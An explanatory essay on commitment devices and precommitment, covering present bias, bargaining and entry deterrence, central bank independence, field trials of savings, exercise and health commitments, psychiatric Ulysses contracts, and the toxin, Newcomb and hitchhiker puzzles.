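# Commitment devices and precommitment: binding the future self, firms and states

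## What a commitment device is and which problems it solves

A commitment device is a voluntary arrangement that removes or penalises some of one's own later options. Precommitment is the act of binding oneself before the moment of choice. The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he knows that once he hears it he will want to steer towards them. So he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

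Most commitment devices are modest. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, mention people who cut up their credit cards, take only a fixed sum of cash on a night out, or check into a motel for the day to get some writing done. They also point out that whether an arrangement is a commitment device depends on the person's motive as well as the terms. A season ticket to the opera is one if someone buys it to stick to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if they buy it for the pleasure of the music.

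A person who breaks a hard commitment loses money or access to something. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a savings account on which the saver forfeits interest after missing a monthly instalment. Another example is the Philippine SEED account, which locked deposits until the saver reached a chosen date or sum. Breaking a soft commitment leads only to embarrassment or a loss of self-respect, as with a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". The stake is what the person loses by breaking the commitment. There is no sharp line between the two types, but the most extreme hard commitments, like Ulysses's ropes, make the forbidden option impossible. Soft commitments seem to be more common, though Bryan and colleagues concede that economic theory explains them badly. It is not obvious why a label on an account should bind anyone.

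People bind themselves for two different reasons. Some, like Ulysses, distrust their own later judgment. Others want to show an opponent that they can't back down, like a general who burns the bridge behind his army, though he may trust his own judgment. Bryan and colleagues use the term "commitment device" only for the first kind of case, while game theorists use it for both.

### A future self who will want something else

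The economist Robert Strotz began the formal study of commitment devices with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), which opens with Ulysses's instructions to his crew. Strotz imagined a person who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth over time but remains free to reconsider it. He proved that, even if nothing unexpected happens, the person will keep to the plan only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each further year of delay takes off the same proportion of value. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same whether viewed from 1956 or from 1957. With any other pattern of discounting, the weights shift as the dates come closer, and the person will want to break the plan.

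According to Strotz, someone who sees this coming can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Or he can give up on the ideal plan and pick the best plan that he will follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz found precommitment common in everyday life. His examples were Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own choice to draw his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, which lost him some interest.

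Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) gave present bias the simple form that most economists now use. He borrowed it from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how much one generation cares about the next. A person counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person. Later costs and benefits are also discounted in the ordinary way, by a factor δ for each period of delay, so the weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², and so on. The drop between today and tomorrow is therefore steeper than any later drop.

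This example shows how a person can fail to follow their own plan. A task requires effort valued at 10 on the day the person does it and brings a benefit valued at 12 the day after. There is no ordinary discounting (δ = 1), and β = 0.75.

- A day ahead, both the cost and the reward lie in the future, so β applies to both: 0.75 × (12 − 10) = +1.5. The task looks worth doing.
- On the day, the cost is immediate and only the reward shrinks: −10 + 0.75 × 12 = −1. The person puts it off.

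The person has received no new information in between. If skipping the task carries a penalty due the next day, the person discounts that penalty just as they discount the reward, so it has to satisfy 0.75 × penalty ≥ 1, which means at least 1.33. A penalty due immediately needs to be only 1.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies to estimate the strength of present bias. For choices about money, they estimate β at 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), and they found no sign of selective reporting. In the example, the person's plan fails only if β is below 10/12, or about 0.83, so someone with β = 0.75 would need help to do the task on the day, while someone with β = 0.94 would not. Cheung and colleagues also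 found more present bias for real effort than for money, but less than for rewards such as actual consumption.

An average also hides how much people differ. In one common test, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one next month, then make the same choice with both dates half a year later. In surveys of microfinance clients that Bryan and colleagues review, 28 per cent of a Philippine sample and 20 per cent of an Indian one took the smaller sum in the first case but waited for the larger one in the second. Such a reversal need not come from present bias. Ariel Rubinstein has suggested that people treat a year and a year plus a day as practically the same delay, and so decide on the size of the reward alone, but see today and tomorrow as different.

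Whether a present-biased person wants a commitment device depends on how well they know their own bias. A sophisticated person knows their own β, a naive person believes it is 1, and a partly naive person knows about the bias but underestimates it. In the example, the sophisticated person accepts a penalty of 1.33 or more and does the task. The naive person sees no need for a penalty because they expect to do the task anyway, and then they put it off.

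The partly naive person can end up the worst off of the three. Suppose they have β = 0.75 but believe it is 0.8. They predict that on the day the task will feel worth −10 + 0.8 × 12 = −0.4, so a penalty of 0.5 would be enough to make them do it. To be safe, they sign up for a penalty of 1. On the day, doing the task feels like −1 and skipping it feels like −0.75, so they skip it and lose the stake. Any penalty between 0.5 and 1.33 seems large enough to them in advance but is too small to work, and leaves them poorer than if they had used no device.

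People may also want fewer options for reasons other than present bias. In a rival theory by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, so a diner who will order the fish in any case may still prefer a restaurant with no steak on the menu. In the β model, that diner has no reason to care, because they would not order the steak anyway.

### Another party who does not believe you

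The economist Thomas Schelling developed his idea of commitment by thinking about conflict. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he watched people do what he had in mind. The result was *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

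Schelling's example is the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 for it, and the seller knows this. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves nothing, because the seller can expect the buyer to give way. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he can prove to the seller that he won't do it. The buyer gains by making a higher price worse for himself, because the seller must now choose between $16,000 and no sale.

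The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Schelling considers a commitment the other side doesn't know about a needless surrender of flexibility. The bet must also stay in force, but Schelling saw that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, in which case it collects nothing. Unless the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons not to deal, the bet only shifts the seller's bargaining from the buyer to the third party.

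The same reasoning covers threats. A threat or promise is credible if it would be in the speaker's interest to carry it out when the time came. Many useful threats fail this test. A union that calls a long strike over a few cents an hour hurts itself as well as the employer, and would prefer not to strike once the threat has failed. But the union can change its own incentives beforehand. Its leaders can stir up the members until any leader who settled for less would lose office, or they can stake the union's reputation with other employers it must bargain with later. If the threat then works, nobody has to carry it out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the award of the economics prize to both men, adds that the commitment must be irreversible or reversible only at a great loss, because one that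 is easy to reverse will not win large concessions.

Economists extended the idea from bargaining to competition between firms. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, studied how an established firm's decisions before a rival enters can change what the rival expects to happen afterwards. In a simple game with invented payoffs, an incumbent earns 10 if no rival enters, 5 if a rival enters and they share the market, and 2 if a rival enters and the incumbent fights, for example by flooding the market to drive the price down. The rival earns 0 by staying out, gains if they share, and loses if they fight. The incumbent may threaten to fight, but once the rival has entered, the incumbent earns more by sharing. The rival expects this and enters, leaving the incumbent with 5.

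Now let the incumbent spend 4 in advance on extra capacity that is useless in peacetime and pays for itself only in a fight.

| What happens | Incumbent without the capacity | Incumbent with the capacity | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Rival enters and they share | 5 | 1 | gains |
| Rival enters and incumbent fights | 2 | 2 | loses |

Each of the incumbent's payoffs is now either lower than before or the same. But if the rival enters, the incumbent now prefers fighting (2) to sharing (1), so its threat to fight is credible. The rival therefore stays out, and the incumbent earns 6 instead of 5.

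The spending has to exceed 3, or sharing would still be the better response to entry, and it has to stay below 5, or the incumbent would do better to let the rival in. It also has to be sunk. If the incumbent could resell the capacity for more than 1 after the rival arrived, sharing would again be the better response and the threat would no longer be credible. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of University of Ferrara lecture slides on Dixit's model, lists the corresponding limits in that model. Sometimes no credible level of capacity keeps the rival out, and sometimes one does but costs more than it brings in.

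Both sides can use the tactic. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each of whom posts a binding final offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. The danger is greater when agents race to commit first. In Dutta's model (*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, 2023), the ability to commit depends on how much a bargainer would lose by backing down, which in turn depends on what each side has demanded. Bargainers who know each other well agree at once, though the model also allows for delay.

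### A government with constant aims

In Schelling's cases the parties want different things. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can have trouble being believed even when it wants exactly what its citizens want and its goals never change. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) retells one of their examples. An uninhabited coast lies in the path of tropical storms, and protecting houses there would cost more than the settlement is worth. It would be best if nobody built there, but once people have built, it is best for the government to protect them. People know this, so they build even if the government announces that it will not help.

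Inflation works in the same way. Firms and unions set wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces, and unemployment falls for a while. So once wages are fixed, a well-meaning government has a reason to allow more inflation than firms and unions expected.

The following scores, again invented, rate each result from the public's point of view. If people expect low inflation and get it, the score is 0. If they expect low and get high, it is +1, because the extra jobs outweigh the harm from rising prices. If they expect high and get high, it is −2. If they expect high and get low, it is −4, because wages are then too high and firms lay people off. Whatever people expect, the government does better by choosing high inflation, because +1 beats 0 and −2 beats −4. People can see this, so they expect high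 inflation, and the country ends up at −2 with no extra jobs. A government able to bind itself to low inflation would have reached 0. According to the *Popular information* page for the 2004 economics prize, policymakers who cannot commit to a rule in advance often produce high inflation despite their stated aim of keeping it low.

One remedy is to hand the decision to somebody else. A central banker who dislikes inflation more than voters do, and whom ministers cannot overrule, will not create surprise inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes that such a banker can serve the public better than an elected politician who would act in the public interest at every moment. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Edward Prescott awarded Nobel Prize*, central banks around the world have sought independence from political influence for this reason. Schelling had described a private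 version, in which a negotiator sends an agent with fixed instructions or different incentives.

Among rich countries in the decades before the reforms of the 1990s, those with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation, without clearly slower growth. In poorer countries, legal independence has been a weaker predictor of low inflation. It is still unclear whether independence itself lowers inflation, because the public's dislike of inflation may be the reason for both the independent bank and the low inflation. Inflation also fell in many countries at once in the 1990s, for reasons that may have had little to do with any one country's laws. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences called the central bank reforms only "arguably" an important factor.

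### The price of binding, and four questions

Given how useful commitment is, Strotz thought the puzzle was why people don't do more of it, not why they do it at all. His answer was uncertainty. People don't know what they will want or what opportunities will turn up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

In the earlier example, the task takes effort worth 10 and brings a benefit worth 12. Suppose the effort rises to 20 if the person falls ill. An unbreakable commitment gains the person 2 when well and loses them 8 when ill, so it is worth making only if the chance of illness is below one in five. A penalty of 1.5 for skipping the task is just large enough to overcome present bias when the person is well, and when ill they can pay it and skip the task. The penalty is worth having as long as the chance of illness is below four in seven, so a weaker device can be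 better than an unbreakable one.

A deeper difficulty is that the earlier self may be wrong. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. If she wants to stop at mile seven, she may be the better judge by then, because she knows how her legs feel and may have forgotten what her last run was like when she signed the contract. Economists often assume that the planner's preferences are the true ones and that β is a mistake. On that assumption, a commitment contract that someone knowingly chooses always makes them better off, but Bryan and colleagues note that the assumption is hard to test.

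Four questions are useful to anyone designing a commitment device or deciding whether to rely on someone else's. What triggers it? Who judges whether the trigger has occurred and whether the person has complied? What does the person lose by breaching it? Who can release the person from it?

Vague triggers give people a way out of a commitment. Schelling noticed that a negotiator can loosen an opponent's commitment by showing that its key term, such as "productivity", has several meanings, so that the opponent's own supporters can no longer tell whether he has kept his word. It also matters who judges whether a commitment was kept, because a reputation is at stake only if outsiders can observe both the promise and the result. A company that pledges to stop work on an AI system once it becomes dangerous may be the only party testing the system, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it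 has kept the pledge.

The cost of a breach should be measured by what the person would actually bear, which may be less than the contract states. Laibson points out that American courts award compensation for losses but generally refuse to enforce penalties meant to deter. Suppose I promise to pay you a large sum if I fail to save. If my failure does you no harm, a court will probably not make me pay, so the promise needs some other backing, such as money handed over in advance.

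Commitment devices also differ in who can release the person or institution they bind. Ulysses chose men who could not hear the song and told them beforehand to ignore his pleas. The house buyer in Schelling's example relied on a third party, whom the seller could pay to release him. If a central bank owes its independence to an ordinary statute, the legislature can end that independence with another, and legislators answer to the same voters who would enjoy the short boom.

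## Binding your own future self: the goal, the stake and the way out

Someone saving for school fees can fail by spending what they have saved or by never putting the money aside. A commitment device may guard against the spending without helping them put money aside, as the best-known trial of such a device showed.

### What to bind

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) designed the SEED account with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Savers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was the only reason to prefer it. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had divided at random into three groups. Marketers visited the first group to encourage saving and offer the account. They visited the second group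 with the same encouragement but no offer, and did not visit the third.

Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened an account. After twelve months, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the third group, a gain equal to 81 per cent of what they had held before. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Compared with people who received only the encouragement, the gain was 288 pesos and not significant, so the visit itself may account for some of the effect.

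Half of the people who opened an account never made a second deposit. Of the 62 who chose a target amount, six reached it within the year. Ashraf and colleagues had thought a target amount was the stronger commitment, because savers who stop halfway cannot get their money back, whereas savers who choose a date can withdraw it then, however little they have deposited. Neither version required further deposits. The bank offered automatic transfers from savers' other accounts, but only two of the 202 savers wanted them, and many said they hardly used their other account.

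In *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), the same researchers found that after 32 months the gain had shrunk to 164 pesos, or 33 per cent, and was no longer statistically significant. Only 26 of the 202 account holders had spent the money on their original goal. People who reached a goal rarely set another, perhaps because the bank did not prompt them. Relatives' objections to locking money away may also have reduced saving. One woman complained that her husband would not let her save because they needed access to the money. People may also have discovered that they had saved more than they wanted to, but this fits badly with the survey, in which those offered the account were more likely than others to say they regretted spending.

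John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested an account that committed savers to making deposits instead. She recruited 913 people in low-income neighbourhoods elsewhere in the same region. Marketers helped them write a savings plan for a coming expense and gave them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. They then offered an instalment account to half of the sample and an account with SEED's terms to a quarter. Instalment savers promised to deposit a fixed sum every week or two and chose their own penalty for default. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest.

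| | Withdrawal lock (SEED's terms) | Fixed instalments with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 42% | 27% |
| Extra savings per person offered, at the goal date | 148 pesos | 429 pesos |
| Takers who followed through | 21% made any deposit after the first | 45% completed the plan |
| Cost of stopping | Savings stay locked | 150 to 300 pesos |

Per month, the lock raised savings by almost exactly as much as SEED had. The instalment account raised them nearly three times as much as the lock, although fewer people took it up. But 55 per cent of those who did defaulted, and each lost about a day's wage.

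Both accounts raised the share of people who bought what they had been saving for, by 12 to 13 percentage points from a base of 41 per cent. But people offered the lock were also 12 points more likely to have borrowed for the purchase. The lock seems to have made them more determined to buy, but not helped them much to pay.

A lock, unlike instalments, can help someone who needs to keep money from other people. John found some evidence that people chose the lock more often if relatives, friends and neighbours made heavy claims on their money, but no such pattern for the instalment account, where savers could always withdraw by accepting the penalty. Instalments are better suited to someone who never gets round to depositing money.

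### How large a stake

Eighty per cent of instalment savers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Of the 63 who defaulted, 35 stopped straight after the opening deposit. Only about 3 per cent of people had an emergency in a given week, so bad luck does not explain the defaults well. John's preferred explanation is that many defaulters misjudged how much pressure they would need.

The partly naive person in the earlier example, where a task costs 10 today and brings 12 tomorrow, made the same mistake. Their β was 0.75 but they believed it was 0.8, so they expected a penalty of 0.5 to be enough when they needed 1.33. In John's model the penalty is due immediately rather than a day later, which lowers both figures, but the person still underestimates the penalty they need.

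The model also implies that people who know themselves better may be less willing to sign up. Suppose two people both have β = 0.5. On the day, the task feels like −10 + 0.5 × 12 = −4, so a penalty due tomorrow has to be at least 8 to get them to do it. One of them knows this, but the other believes β is 0.8 and expects a penalty of 0.5 to be enough. Now suppose each has a one-in-four chance of falling ill and having to pay because they can't do the task.

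- The first person expects to gain 2 three times in four and lose 8 once in four: 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.5. They decline.
- The second expects 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 0.5 = +1.375. They sign up, and then skip the task whether they are ill or well.

John's data fit this pattern. She identified present-biased people from their choices between sums of money at different dates. To gauge their self-knowledge, she asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and compared how many they would ideally use in the first year with how many they would be tempted to use. Among the present-biased, those who reported more temptation took the instalment account less often, chose higher penalties when they took it, and were less likely to default. The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because it includes people who declined the account and so could not default. Among takers alone,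 the difference points the same way but is not statistically significant.

A designer might respond by setting a minimum penalty. In the first example, a minimum of 1.5 would either get the task done or deter the person from signing. A minimum of 1 would only double the loss of someone who had planned to risk 0.5. John's bank set a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, depending on the goal, which was apparently too low for many customers.

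Large stakes can work when people set themselves modest goals. In a data-entry trial that John reviews, 36 per cent of workers chose a contract that halved their earnings for the day if they missed a target they had set. They met the target 97 per cent of the time. In most of the other trials she lists, far fewer of the people who signed up followed through. For example, 20 per cent of people who bet money on losing weight won their bets.

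In a Philippine trial called CARES, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. According to John, 11 per cent of those offered the contract accepted it, and the offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points. Of those who accepted, 66 per cent failed the test and lost 277 pesos on average.

A high default rate does not settle whether a device was worth offering. If the offer had no effect on smokers who declined it, the 3-point rise must come from the 11 in every hundred who accepted, so the contract led roughly a quarter of them to quit. Quitting smoking is probably worth far more than several lost stakes. But the people who lose their stakes are not the ones who quit, and nobody can tell in advance which group they will be in. John adds that some people may benefit from trying even if they fail.

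### Whether to offer one at all

Economists often treat take-up of commitment devices as evidence that people know they have a self-control problem, since it is hard to see why anyone else would give up options for nothing. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this interpretation in *Who Chooses Commitment?* by offering the same people opposite commitments.

Their subjects were 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks, and 49 per cent preferred the conditional payment. They also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited *fewer* than 12 times, and answered both questions again with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted the contracts to go less, depending on the threshold. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more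 also accepted the one to go less at the same threshold.

A person might have good reason to want either contract, but a self-control problem can't explain wanting both. Misreading the question doesn't explain it either, because people who expected to visit frequently thought they were likely to fulfil the first contract and unlikely to fulfil the second. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people judge the value of such contracts with a good deal of error, or feel some pressure to say yes.

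Just over half of those who accepted a contract to go more turned down one to go less, so they may have chosen deliberately. But even this group did not score higher on a separate measure of how much people wanted to change their own behaviour, based on how much members would pay for a small reward per visit. Some members also received a record of their past visits and a warning that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will come. This made them more realistic about themselves and lowered take-up of the contracts to go more by 8 percentage points. John's more self-aware savers had also been reluctant to commit.

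The 12-visit contract added about 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it, and about 4 among people who had not. But 35 per cent of those who chose it and received it missed the threshold and did not receive the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took this contract were worse off by $18.69 on average, even after counting the health benefits of the extra exercise. Their estimate uses a model in which members' average β is 0.55 and they believe it to be 0.84.

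A subsidy of $1.90 per visit for every member would raise average attendance by as much as the contract does, and in the model it does more good. The subsidy spreads the extra visits over all members, while the contract concentrates them on the people who take it, who have to come on days when coming is a greater burden. The subsidy also rewards every visit equally, whereas under the contract people put off their visits early in the month and then cram them in before the deadline.

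The comparison is most useful to an employer or a government, because people can't subsidise themselves. The model treats the subsidy and the forfeited payments as transfers that cancel out for society. It also assumes that people's long-run preferences are their true ones, which Bryan and colleagues found hard to test. Other exercise trials have had better results. The review *Interventions to increase physical activity* (2022) reports that contracts in which people staked their own money have raised activity for long periods, sometimes years.

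The case for commitment is stronger when people lose nothing by failing. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,232 men at high risk of HIV, recruited in bars in Zomba, a city in Malawi where clinics offer free tests without appointments. The researchers offered some men an appointment at a clinic and time of their choice. Others could stake $1.38, about half a day's income, on getting tested within the study period. A third group was offered both, and a fourth neither.

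In the last group, 11 per cent got tested. Offering an appointment raised this by 16 percentage points, offering the stake by 8, and offering both by 18, which was not significantly more than the appointment alone. Of the men who took up the stake without an appointment, 64 per cent lost their money. Appointments had the largest effect on men who had asked for the stake, which suggests that here, unlike at the gym, men who wanted a commitment were more likely to need one.

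Men with appointments also received a reminder call two days before, so the trial does not isolate the difference between a soft commitment and a hard one. Derksen and colleagues doubt that the call explains the whole effect. Of the men who got tested after a reminder, 67 per cent came on the day of their appointment, whereas a reminder alone should have produced visits spread over the following days or weeks.

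An appointment also suits a task that takes one visit, such as getting tested, better than one that takes months, such as saving. In John's trial, only one of the 582 people who had a written savings plan and an ordinary account, but no binding one, reached the planned amount. Soft commitments also do little for people who don't want the outcome. Derksen and colleagues cite a study in which appointments failed to raise COVID vaccination among vaccine-hesitant people. An appointment is worth trying before a penalty when the task is a single errand that people already mean to run.

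### Who judges, and how to leave

How well a stake binds someone depends partly on how hard it is to cheat the test that decides whether they lose it. The nicotine test in CARES was hard for smokers to dispute. Reaching the target amount in SEED was easier to fake. Ashraf and colleagues point out that a saver could have borrowed the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, shown it to the bank and withdrawn everything, though they saw no sign that anyone did.

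The website stickK lets users write their own contracts, name a referee to confirm their reports and choose who receives the money if they fail. A referee who is a close friend may prefer to forgive a lapse. Schelling saw the same weakness in a bet whose holder can release the bettor. The recipient matters because someone who loses $100 to a charity they admire feels the loss as less than $100. Some stickK users therefore name a cause they dislike. The bank in John's study gave the penalties to large, remote charities, and she found that people's attitudes to charity predicted neither take-up nor default. The bank didn't keep the money itself because many people in the area distrusted banks and might have suspected its motives.

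Beeminder, a service that tracks progress towards a goal and charges users who fall behind, raises the stake after each failure. This helps people who don't know how large a penalty they need. Suppose the person with β = 0.75 begins with a stake of 0.5 that doubles after each failure. They lose 0.5, then 1, and start doing the task when the stake reaches 2. They have paid 1.5 to find the right stake, and each completed task is worth 2 to them. The method fails if they give up after the second loss.

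Beeminder users can make a goal easier, but only after a delay. In the β model, even a short delay can work because a person who would gladly cancel today's task still thinks tomorrow's is worth doing. If they can change the terms only for tomorrow or later, they won't want to loosen them unless something has really changed.

A delay doesn't help someone who falls ill this morning, so a device also needs an escape clause for emergencies. SEED released savers who brought a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member or official proof that they had moved away. Nobody used these exits in the first six months, and John reports the same for similar terms in her trial. Requiring documents that a tempted saver can't easily produce seems to keep such a clause from becoming a loophole, though six months is a short test.

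The question of release is hardest in psychiatric Ulysses contracts. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, may know from experience that in a manic episode they will spend their savings, wreck their marriage and insist that nothing is wrong. While well, they sign a document that gives up their right to refuse treatment in the next episode and authorises doctors to treat them even if they object.

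The argument for honouring such a contract rests on the patient's autonomy. The doctors would be enforcing a decision the patient made with a clear head and full knowledge of the illness, much as Ulysses's crew followed his earlier order to keep him tied to the mast when he later told them to release him. Without the contract, the patient may not get help until the episode has done the damage they wanted to prevent.

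The objection is that the person refusing treatment is also the patient who will undergo it. If they have plainly lost the capacity to decide, many legal systems allow doctors to treat them anyway, and the contract serves mainly as evidence of what they would want. The contract matters most early in an episode, when the patient can still follow an argument and give reasons. The refusal may then be a symptom, or it may rest on something the patient has learned since signing, such as how bad a drug's side effects are. Bryan and colleagues' runner had the same claim at mile seven to know better than her earlier self, but nobody was proposing to restrain her.

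Proposed safeguards are meant to reduce the risk of error. An independent clinician confirms that the patient has capacity when signing and that no relative or doctor has pressured them to sign. The contract describes the early signs that trigger it in the patient's own words, and lists the treatments it permits and for how long. Someone other than the treating doctor checks that the signs are present. The patient can revoke the contract while well, and reviews it after each episode, when they can say whether they are glad that others overrode their refusal. Someone must still judge whether a patient who asks to be released is well enough for the request to count.

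## Committing when others can predict your choice

A lock or a stake affects a person when they act. Sometimes another party acts first, based on what it expects the person to do, and the person has no lock or stake to show it. The outcome then depends on whether the person can simply decide now to do something unpleasant later, and whether the other party can tell that they mean it.

### The toxin puzzle

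In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. The money will reach your account hours before the time for drinking, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

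The money is harder to win than it looks, even though most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. By the afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking will bring you only pain. You therefore expect to change your mind, which means you don't intend to drink. An ordinary commitment device would solve the problem, such as a contract that gives everything you own to a political party you dislike if you fail to drink. But the billionaire's terms rule this out, along with hypnosis and similar tricks.

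Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. An intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, and you have no reason to drink, so you can't simply order yourself to intend it at midnight. You can't form an intention just because you would be rewarded for having it, any more than you can form a belief that way.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argued that a rational person can form the intention to drink, and will then drink. He compared whole courses of action. You can intend to drink and then do so, which brings a million dollars and a day's illness, or you can do neither. You can't choose to form the intention and then not drink, because someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink. The best course you can choose therefore includes drinking, and Gauthier considered that reason enough to drink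 when the afternoon comes.

Edward McClennen had reached a similar answer in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute agent settles on the best plan and carries it out even when a later step looks bad taken by itself. Strotz's consistent planner would foresee refusing to drink the toxin and so would give up the million.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects that a good reason to form an intention need not be a good reason to act on it. You get the million just for intending to drink the toxin. By the afternoon, you do better by not drinking, even if the plan to drink served your interests the night before. Levy thinks Gauthier has not ruled out the simpler description that it is rational to make yourself do something irrational. The dispute is partly about what to call rational. In practice, someone who will reason in the afternoon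 as Levy describes won't get the money unless the scanner makes a mistake.

Gauthier's test for carrying out a commitment is whether doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment at all. Suppose a neighbour will help with your harvest next week only if she expects you to help with hers a fortnight later. You are about to move to Florida, so you have no reputation to protect. Returning her help still passes the test, because you end up better off than if you had harvested alone.

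Threats usually don't work on someone who can predict your choice. Suppose I threaten to stop maintaining a lane I share with a neighbour unless she does her part, and she ignores me. Letting the lane decay would leave me worse off than if I had never made the threat, so I won't do it, and if she knows how I reason, she won't believe me. Gauthier allowed one exception. A firm with a general policy of retaliating against price cuts may gain enough from the policy to cover the cost of sometimes having to retaliate. But no such gain could make up for carrying out what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. He concluded that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat.

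### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which a predictor forecasts an act, whereas the scanner in the toxin puzzle detects an intention. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

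Suppose you hear about the offer before the predictor makes its forecast, and can bind yourself to taking one box or both. Let p be the chance that the predictor is right. Binding yourself to one box pays p × $1,000,000 on average. Binding yourself to both pays (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 on average, because you find the million only if the predictor is wrong. Binding yourself to one box is better whenever p is above 0.5005.

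| Predictor's accuracy | Bound to take one box | Bound to take both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

So the predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin toss. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should bind yourself in this situation if you can. By binding, he means turning your later self into something like an automaton that takes one box without deciding anything.

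Philosophers disagree about what people who have not bound themselves should do. Suppose the predictor has already filled the boxes when you first hear of them. Your choice can't change their contents, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. Yet most people who reason this way leave with $1,000, while most who take one box leave with a million. Some philosophers conclude that you should act as if you had bound yourself. Schwarz accepts that a rational agent may end up taking one box because of an earlier commitment, but denies that an unbound agent can rationally decide to.

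Becoming a habitual one-boxer now would earn you more if you later met such a predictor, but you might instead meet one who rewards habitual two-boxers. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only if she thinks you would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes from the demon, but habitual one-boxers then get $1,000 and habitual two-boxers get $1,001,000. You can't say which habit would earn you more unless you know which case you are more likely to meet.

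One reader of Schwarz's blog replied that people constantly judge our character to decide whether to trust us, while hardly anyone rewards us for being untrustworthy. That seems right about everyday life, but it makes the case for the habit depend on which predictors are common, as Schwarz said.

### Paying the driver

Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer to everyday trust. You are dying in the desert with no money on you when a driver stops. He is very good at reading people, and will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 once you get there. He can't make you pay in town. If you would then decide only by what you gain from paying, he can see that in your face, and he leaves you to die.

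You can't sign a contract or hand over a deposit in the desert, so the advice to bind yourself if you can doesn't help. This is why many writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, want a theory of rational choice on which even an unbound agent pays. Treating your choice as evidence of what the predictor did favours one box in Newcomb's problem, because taking one box is a sign that the million is there. But it gives you no reason to pay the driver, because once you are in town you already know that the driver rescued you. Real hitchhikers might still pay out of gratitude or honesty, so the problem is hardest for an agent that has neither.

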